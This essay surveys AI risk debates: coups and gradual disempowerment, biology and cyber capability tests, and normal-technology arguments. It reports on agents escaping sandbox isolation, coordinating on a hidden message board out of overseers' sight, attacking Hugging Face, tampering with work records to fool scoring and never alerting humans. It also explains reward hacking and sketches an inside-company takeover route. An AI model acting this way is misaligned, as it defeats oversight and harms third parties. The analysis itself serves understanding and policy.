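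How someone took power would depend on where they started. An elected leader could dismantle the checks on their office and replace officials who resigned in protest with AI. Someone who controlled automated armed forces, openly or through loyalties secretly built into them, could stage a military coup. A company with a long technological lead could in principle build enough military strength to defy the state, but it would have to hide the weapons and factories from a government that had strong reasons to look for them.

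Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to forbid their models to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, seize power. They recommend audits for hidden loyalties, protection against tampering, and more openness about what models can do and how companies use their computing power. They would give several independent groups access to the strongest systems, so that nobody has sole access. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it.

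It is hard to write a rule for when an AI system should refuse to help with a possible coup. If a president dismisses an electoral commission and claims emergency powers, the system may have to judge whether that is a coup while the courts are still hearing the case. A system that refuses too readily could paralyse a lawful government, and if it also resists correction, it is a step towards humans losing control of AI. Giving more groups access to a dangerous model also creates more opportunities for someone to steal or misuse it.

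Nobody has seized power in this way. The case for taking the possibility seriously rests on how much past coups depended on cooperation and on a projection of what AI will be able to do. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust AI systems to do what soldiers and officials do now, and few people could stop those systems if they turned out to have aims of their own.

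### What votes and shares would still be worth

People can use the vote to protect themselves as long as nobody takes it away. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, acknowledges that AI systems may come to control a large part of the economy. It proposes redistribution, perhaps focused on people who lose their jobs to automation, and predicts that politics will deal with other losses of influence, since humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

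Pensioners are some evidence for this. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, and politicians who try to cut pensions often regret it. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the same treatment. No country has had to decide how generous to be when hardly anybody works.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect democracies to check the power of technology companies and the autonomous AI they are developing. It points out that free elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence. But the same democracies also introduced progressive taxes and competition law, so voters could evidently restrain private power to some extent, at least while the economy needed them.

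Kulveit worries that people could keep their formal power but find that it no longer has any effect. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. Voters could end up in his position, with AI systems running ministries in their name. But kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings, aware of those precedents, gave up their remaining powers more peacefully. If voters defended their power as stubbornly as the earlier kings did, the result would look more like the conflict Jedlička expects than a decline that nobody notices.

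People could also protect themselves by owning shares. If companies replace their staff with AI, the profits go to shareholders, so people could live on dividends instead of wages. They could even have AI systems invest for them. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic when the paper came out. They add that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state to protect their property because, unlike workers, they may have no other way to support themselves if they lose it.

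Shares would in any case mainly protect the people who own them. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes British research in which the highest-paid workers got the smallest proportion of their income from wages and held the most wealth. They also tended to have jobs that AI would assist rather than replace. These people could keep or increase their influence while most others lost theirs. Humans would still be in charge, but power would be concentrated in fewer of them, even if nobody had planned it.

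### An AI assistant for every citizen

Since chatbots spread, more people without lawyers have been winning settlements in the US federal courts, so AI may already be giving individuals some leverage over larger opponents. With more capable assistants that put their users first, citizens might understand every bill before parliament, challenge unfair contracts and organise more easily.

Kulveit supports giving people such assistants but doesn't think they would be enough, because companies and governments would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are human too, and she can sometimes outwit them. In future, her cheap assistant might face a much more powerful system that the company can afford to run for longer. The company could also have all its systems share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal assistants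 would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state committed to preserving their influence.

Under one proposal, the government would give each citizen an equally powerful AI representative, so that the rich couldn't buy better ones, and the representatives would debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. But this requires a government that wants its citizens to be powerful, and the fear is that governments will lose their reasons to want that.

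An assistant might also weaken the person it helps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI system and defines an index of what she has lost by time t. In simplified notation:

disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser, t)]

V(alone) is how well she could have done at the start without an adviser, judged by her own goals. The other term is how well she can now expect to do by the same goals, given how the relationship has developed. If she could have scored 70 points alone and can now expect 60, the index is 10. If the advice is good and she can expect 85, the index is −15, so she has gained.

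Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person being advised can secure less by ignoring the adviser and acting on her own. For example, someone who has let an AI system manage her money for ten years may want the same things as before but no longer know how to move her savings without it. Limiting the adviser's influence from outside also limits this loss. The model does not cover advice that changes a person's goals, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from a culture that AI systems produce.

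*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The potential for severe harm of this kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Following advice didn't count as harmful in itself. With enough users, a rare problem can still affect many people, but a conversation that might mislead someone falls far short of the public losing control of its government.

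The study suggests that before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they could win anyway, and more of the work that matters to the economy and culture would then drift from what people want. The conversations can't show whether this is happening, because they don't record which teams win.

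### Whether rival AI developers would keep one another in check

A would-be dictator with a powerful AI system is less frightening if his opponents have one too. Competing developers could also examine each other's models for hidden loyalties, and a ministry that used systems from several suppliers could notice when one gave oddly different advice.

Competition also weakens the comparison with oil. The owner of an oilfield knows roughly what it contains, but an AI company has to keep spending so that rivals don't overtake it with better and cheaper systems. If rivals force prices down, much of the benefit goes to customers, leaving less profit for an owner or a government to live on. According to *How to Count AIs*, where the gains will go is a hard question that depends on conditions in many markets.

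Rivalry is much less useful against gradual disempowerment, because it is one of the causes. Companies that keep their staff are at a disadvantage when their competitors automate, as are governments that keep human officers in charge when other armies automate. Even against a coup, rivalry helps only while the rivals have similar capabilities. If progress were ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, a developer with a six-month lead would be ahead by five years of progress at today's pace, and its competitors might find out too late what it could do.

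### Whether the danger depends on disobedient AI

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are cases of dangers that researchers already knew about. In some, the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers and users don't share. In others, some people use AI to gain power over everyone else. He asks why a minister whose AI does what she wants wouldn't notice she was losing power and change its instructions.

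Kulveit answers that it depends on whom the AI obeys. If the US government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials might do little more than approve what the systems propose, since the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. If the systems serve the president personally, the country is turning from a republic into a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson is unconvinced by the first possibility, because an AI system that faithfully served the state ought to protect citizens, which is one of the state's official purposes.

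Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines people accepting a deal in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years and their AI then gets full control of their domain. People who refused such deals could lose out to those who accepted them. Davidson agrees that competition could push people to hand control to AI too early, but he would call the result a handover to misaligned AI.

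The disagreement affects which remedies would be enough. If Davidson is right, research that makes AI reliably follow people's wishes, along with safeguards against coups, would remove most of the danger. Kulveit thinks AI that does what its developer wants would not be enough, because companies and states would use it to serve their own interests, which match the public's less closely once they no longer need the public.

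### What would be visible early

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 percent. If other states came to depend on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

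Such a change could happen while public finances looked excellent. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on wages. Ten years later it collects €160 billion, of which €40 billion comes from wages. It has 60 percent more money, but the share that depends on people's work has fallen from a half to a quarter. That share can also fall because a population ages or because parliament raises sales taxes, so a fall alone would be weak evidence of the change. A fall would be more worrying if the government was also cutting spending on schools and job training, since Drago and Laine's theory predicts that it would stop investing in workers it no longer needs.

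In government offices, auditors could count the decisions on benefits, visas and taxes that no official has considered, and record how often officials overrule the AI system's recommendations when they do review them. If officials almost never overrule it, either the system is very good or they have stopped checking. Auditors could find out which by planting a few cases with obvious errors. They could also check whether the office could still pay next month's pensions if it had to switch the system off.

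Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and on the point at which that loss of influence becomes critical. Work has begun on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people are losing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control within armed forces could shrink in steps too small to notice until people have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment, which the field still lacks, and for long-term studies of military systems that might detect a trend early.

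An army could already count how many people would have to go along with an unlawful order. A commander who needs a battalion to clear a square of protesters depends on several hundred soldiers who can refuse, while one who can do it with a fleet of drones and six operators only has to find six people willing to obey.

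## The case that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control come first

Many of the people most worried about AI would first deal with the dangers that could kill a great many people within weeks or leave humanity unable to recover. Someone might use AI to make a virus and start a pandemic, or to attack power grids and hospitals. AI systems might also escape human control altogether. These people put harm to institutions later because they think it is easier to recover from. A court can work through a backlog, and a ruler who relies on drones will eventually die.

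In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of AI systems that develop unintended goals, small groups that use AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and states that use it for totalitarian rule. He also discusses slower harms, including upheaval at work and the concentration of wealth. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," he writes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to Quartz, Amodei thinks the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race to build AI can be trusted to slow it down. He is in that race himself, which is a reason to look for evidence from outside the AI companies.

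### Failures that leave no second chance

After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines change their procedures, which makes the next crash less likely. Courts, regulators and armies also learn largely from their failures. Learning from failure works only if enough people and institutions survive the first one.

Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of it happening at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. If people can recover from it, they might halve the risk after it first happens. Otherwise, they have to reduce the risk beforehand or accept it.

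The same reasoning affects the order in which a government should act. Hiring court clerks a year late makes people wait longer for judgments that year, but a government that delays its defences against an unrecoverable disaster by a year accepts a 1 percent chance that it will never build them. Preparation matters even more when attacks are fast, because a government that took 92 days to learn of one computer breach could not improvise a response to an attack that was over in a week.

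This argument depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which nobody has measured. If the chance were one in a million, the money would probably be better spent on the clerks. The argument also assumes that no smaller failures would come before the worst one for people to learn from. Slow harms can also be permanent, such as a lasting loss of human influence, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to put weapons and rogue AI first. The case for putting them first needs evidence that these dangers are close and that people would have little time to react.

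### What novices managed in a laboratory

Few people both want to start a pandemic and know how to make a dangerous virus. Amodei fears that AI will give that knowledge to people who want to start one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. They cite a 2026 report by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues among publications that treat biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks to study.

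In the study, 153 people had access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

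Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

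Participants with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. More of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers when a task called for specific genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like.

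The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result about planning. Non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only internet access, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both findings can be true, because someone can write a sound plan and still contaminate the cells.

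The trial could understate the danger today, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and many were not skilled at getting good answers from them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the attackers it considered have far more money and skill than the people in the trial.

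In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A chatbot can't provide equipment or hands-on skill. These physical obstacles are the best reason to doubt that good answers about biology will soon produce many capable attackers.

Progress in the early stages may still matter. In the US federal courts, easier drafting probably brought in people who would otherwise never have started a case. If AI similarly led more people to attempt a biological weapon, the number of successes could rise even if each person's chances stayed the same. The study couldn't measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers recruited and paid every participant.

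### Simulated attacks on company networks

A cyberattack has fewer physical obstacles, since an AI agent can carry out most of it from a computer. AISI tests this ability on two simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete that attack.

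AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model did better, completing the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and beating the other network, which no model had done before, in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had improved its model between the two rounds of tests, so a government that tested only the first version would have underestimated the later one.

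AISI also estimates an 80 percent time horizon for shorter hacking tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. The latest figures are imprecise because the longest tasks in the collection no longer challenge these models much, and only six tasks take a human expert eight hours or more.

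The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. These advantages matter more in a long attack than in a short one. If a failed step ended the attack and all 32 steps were equally hard, a 60 percent success rate would require about 98.4 percent reliability at each step. Defences that lowered that reliability to 95 percent would cut the success rate to 19 percent, and defences that lowered it to 90 percent would cut the success rate to about 3 percent. Real defences would probably help less, because an agent can retry a failed step. An attacker could also send the same agent against a thousand companies, and at a 3 percent success rate it would succeed against about 30 of them.

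In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking help. These refusals protect people only while OpenAI keeps control of the model and rivals with fewer restrictions are less capable. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon roughly match the capabilities of its July models.

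Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses. AISI says defenders report significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face used another company's AI to defend itself in July. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to get the repair installed on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one machine without it. A large software company may do this within hours, while a small hospital may take months. AISI's published results can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. It plans to add active defences to its tests.

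Cyberattacks also fit the argument about irreversible harm less well than pandemics do. A company can often restore its files from a backup, and engineers can usually restart a power station. An attack would kill many people only if it shut down hospitals, water or electricity for a long time, or gave someone access to weapons.

### How training can produce aims nobody chose

In biological and cyber misuse, the AI does what an attacker wants, but the way developers train AI systems can cause loss of control even when everyone involved has good intentions.

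In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The program can reward only what it can check, which may differ from what the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

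Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, can solve 60 honestly, and can't solve the other 40 because they contain mistakes. A version that says it can't solve those 40 scores 60. A version that cheats on them and goes undetected half the time scores 80, so training favours cheating. The score also doesn't show whether the model has learned to do the work and cheat only when stuck, or to satisfy the scoring program by any available means.

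Another part of the argument for loss of control is that passwords, computing power and access to other machines help an agent with almost any task. Avoiding interruption also helps, because an agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off. A model trained on enough long tasks might therefore learn to seek access and avoid being stopped, even if nobody asked it to and it had no hostility to people. The more capable the model became, the harder it would be for people to notice and correct this behavior.

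Developers can train against these habits. If the scoring program gave a point for correctly reporting an impossible task, the honest version in the example would score 100 and beat the cheating version. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training. But a developer can give that point only if it knows which tasks are impossible, and on hard tasks it may not know. A model could also learn to cheat only where the scoring program is unlikely to detect it.

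### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

Some agents found a way to leave messages for others on one of OpenAI's internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5 percent were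 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that a second check would disqualify anyone who had got a code the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the attacks could not have improved their scores. Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal answers, and Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for these.

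The agents divided up the work, gave one another assignments and asked for approval before risky steps. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own task. OpenAI attributes part of this to training in which agents legitimately work together, and found that the behavior had spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

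Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and others took part but kept to some limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

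The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the same finding. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the attack, since many other things shape a model's behaviour.

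### How far the attack was from a takeover

*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the attack as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that the systems did something that would be a serious felony for a human. The agents certainly acted against OpenAI's wishes, but it is less clear that OpenAI couldn't have stopped them. Its security system raised an alarm only on 19 July, and staff then began shutting down the tests.

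The incident is good evidence that today's agents can do large-scale damage that nobody asked for, while recognising that it is outside their task. It is weak evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. The agents were trying to pass a test, and activity on the message board fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. But agents left notes for their successors, and a later group found the board and took up some of the same methods. A harmful project may therefore continue without any AI system having a lasting aim, as long as new agents keep reading and following old instructions.

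The investigators also found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to hide from humans, such as harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale, but they were trying to fool the automatic scoring.

These findings support only limited conclusions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the attacking agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

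A takeover could begin inside an AI company. Agents might secretly keep copies of themselves running there, weaken the systems meant to detect them and influence the training of later models. If staff handed more of their work to those models, and governments and armies came to depend on them, the agents might eventually gain control of weapons. For this to happen, people would have to miss or tolerate each stage. The July agents had some of the necessary abilities. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they showed no plan to use that access for anything like this.

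This route also partly answers the objection that software can't conquer the world without factories, robots and power stations. People would run those for the AI system as long as they believed it was working for them. But this works only if the system can stay hidden or keep people's trust for years, which would take far more patience and secrecy than agents showed in July.

### Whether better-run tests would have prevented it

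Another reply is that the incident resulted from a badly run experiment. OpenAI had switched off many of the protections that its customers' agents have, to learn what the models could do without them. In later tests, the standard instructions and controls from ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

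These are strong reasons to think that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but they give less assurance about the next one. A hundredfold reduction could still leave many incidents among billions of runs. Developers also have to remove some protections when they test how dangerous a model is. Monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend, which the July agents did freely.

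CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June also counts against blaming the hacking test, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. But that agent also lacked the usual safeguards, so neither case shows that agents with full safeguards would behave this way.

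The Hugging Face attack was also a failure that OpenAI survived and could learn from. The company delayed training runs and tightened its controls. This is some evidence against the fear that the first serious failure will be too severe to recover from. But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to learn. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the internal system they were using, and security staff repaired it. The repair happened to wipe the message board, but the people in charge did not yet understand that agents had been communicating through it. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

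Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause whatever the agents are doing.

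## The case that institutions will slow AI and adapt to it

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small example of an organisation changing its habits after an accident. In their April 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect people to deal with most of AI's effects in similarly ordinary ways. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most people's lives. They present the idea as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. They call it their median expectation and don't attach probabilities to it.

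The view combines two claims, that institutions will slow AI down and that they will adapt to it, and either can be true without the other. A hospital that takes ten years to approve a diagnostic system protects its patients from hasty use, but it may also be ten years late in deciding what to do about patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a program that helps engineers write code. People and firms then decide whether to use the products. Finally, organisations rearrange their work, and legislatures and professions change their rules, to get the full benefit.

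Each stage has its own delays. In his slides on AI as Normal Technology for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A useful product also has to be reliable. Software that gets 99 out of 100 drug doses right might score very well on a benchmark, but a hospital that writes 2,000 prescriptions a day would have to catch 20 wrong doses a day.

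Narayanan's example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor correct several misreadings of their view. They predict that AI will have slow effects even if it improves quickly, and they don't expect it to stop improving. They found it strange that some readers came to favor their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing. On their reasoning, neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough shows whether they are right. The main test of their economic forecast is therefore how people use AI, and benchmark results provide little evidence about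 that.

They give a similar answer to people who think AI will soon improve itself. They think self-improvement would not overcome the main obstacles, because a better-designed system would still need a licence and someone would still have to persuade hospitals to reorganise their wards. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

### Strict rules in hospitals, few for chatbots at home

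AI adoption is likely to be slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences. Doctors who rely on bad software risk a malpractice suit and a complaint to their professional body, and regulators have to approve many medical devices before anyone can sell them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, much of it for routine work such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

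However, regulation has not stopped medical AI from reaching the market. City Journal reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved about 40 clinical AI systems ten years ago and has now approved more than 1,200, most of them to help doctors read scans. Approval doesn't show how many hospitals use a system or how well they check it. An expert in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) says that some hospitals can't afford to evaluate and monitor these products themselves.

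The rules also have large gaps. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), the FDA's authority doesn't extend to administrative software, wellness apps or many of the programs that advise doctors. A chatbot that offers mental health support can reach millions of people before anyone has shown it is safe. A hospital's caution therefore does little to protect a patient who asks a chatbot at home whether to stop taking her tablets.

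### Controlling a system without outthinking it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is different from power, and that people can limit a system's power from outside. They dispute the assumption, held by many people who fear loss of control, that a more intelligent system will eventually outwit whoever supervises it. A bank, for example, can cap the amount an AI agent transfers in a day, keep a record the agent can't alter and require a human signature for large payments, all without understanding how the agent reasons.

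Narayanan and Kapoor also reject comparing an advanced AI system with a person working unaided, because people owe most of their abilities to tools, and those tools now include AI. An auditor, for example, could use one system to check another. They conclude that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The paper rejects six claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. The attack on Hugging Face gives that objection some support, since OpenAI's agents got past the isolation meant to contain them.

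Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had switched off many of its usual protections for that test. This defends the controls well, but it is less convincing as support for the claim that control is easy, since OpenAI knows more about supervising AI agents than almost any of its customers and still failed to do it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

External controls work only if the person running the system wants them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss people who want to do harm. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow economic change but thinks AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against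 attackers, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to restriction mainly because it depends on a single barrier. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with enormous effort, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable ingredient. The basic methods are well known, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading for longer than that, a government might have to license every capable model and ban open ones. They fear that such powers would become permanent, because AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses.

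Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could have companies screen orders for synthetic biological material more thoroughly, and could pay security experts to look for flaws in the software of schools and hospitals. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They also support some regulation of AI, including auditing and transparency requirements, and accept that briefly limiting access to a new model may give defenders time to prepare. A Jotwell review adds that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

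The weakest part of this proposal is its timing. If a dangerous capability becomes widely available within months, defenders have only those months to prepare, but a small hospital may need years to replace its computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, and they blame the US system's many opportunities to block or delay a decision. Their remedy therefore depends on a kind of policymaking that they say the United States is bad at.

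### Sixteen years from the first big worm to a default firewall

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of adaptation is computer security. In November 1988, a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, disabled several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. The US government soon funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such incidents. But in February 2000, a 15-year-old in Canada still knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline, and later worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default in August 2004, almost 16 years after the 1988 worm.

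Computer security improved without anyone having to ban computers or restrict access to the internet. Companies wrote safer software, tested it automatically, paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at distributing repairs. Attackers could also use automatic tools to find flaws, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

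Some organisations stayed exposed even when a defence was available. In May 2017, British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments because of WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Most of the losses were money and time, so society could generally tolerate learning this slowly, but the same pace would be too slow for engineered pandemics.

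The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) draws a darker lesson from the printing press, which it says led to civil wars and uprisings and, eventually, to the consolidation of the modern nation-state. In that case, adaptation partly meant replacing the old institutions, and most people who lived through the wars never saw the benefits.

### Slow take-up by firms, fast take-up by individuals

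In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that said they used AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031. But growth may not stay steady, since new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. A bakery with three employees also counts as much as a large bank in this figure.

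McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this result if firms were buying AI products before reorganising their work. It could also mean that the products were less useful than buyers had hoped.

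Individuals took up chatbots much more quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this figure misleading, because it counts curious people who tried a free product, and the total had only doubled a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures date from 2025 or earlier, so current use may be higher.

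*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) likewise finds nothing unusual in how people are adopting generative AI, and calls it boring.

Light use of AI can still create a lot of work for someone else. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, the host Jordan Schneider says he made one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. Drafting them may have taken him a few minutes, which would make little difference in a survey of working hours, and he didn't have to wait for the agencies to adopt AI. This is a serious gap in the argument that institutions determine how fast AI takes effect. Safety reviews and procurement rules control how a court uses AI, but they don't limit what people send to it. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about attackers, and it applies equally to honest people with a complaint.

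### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

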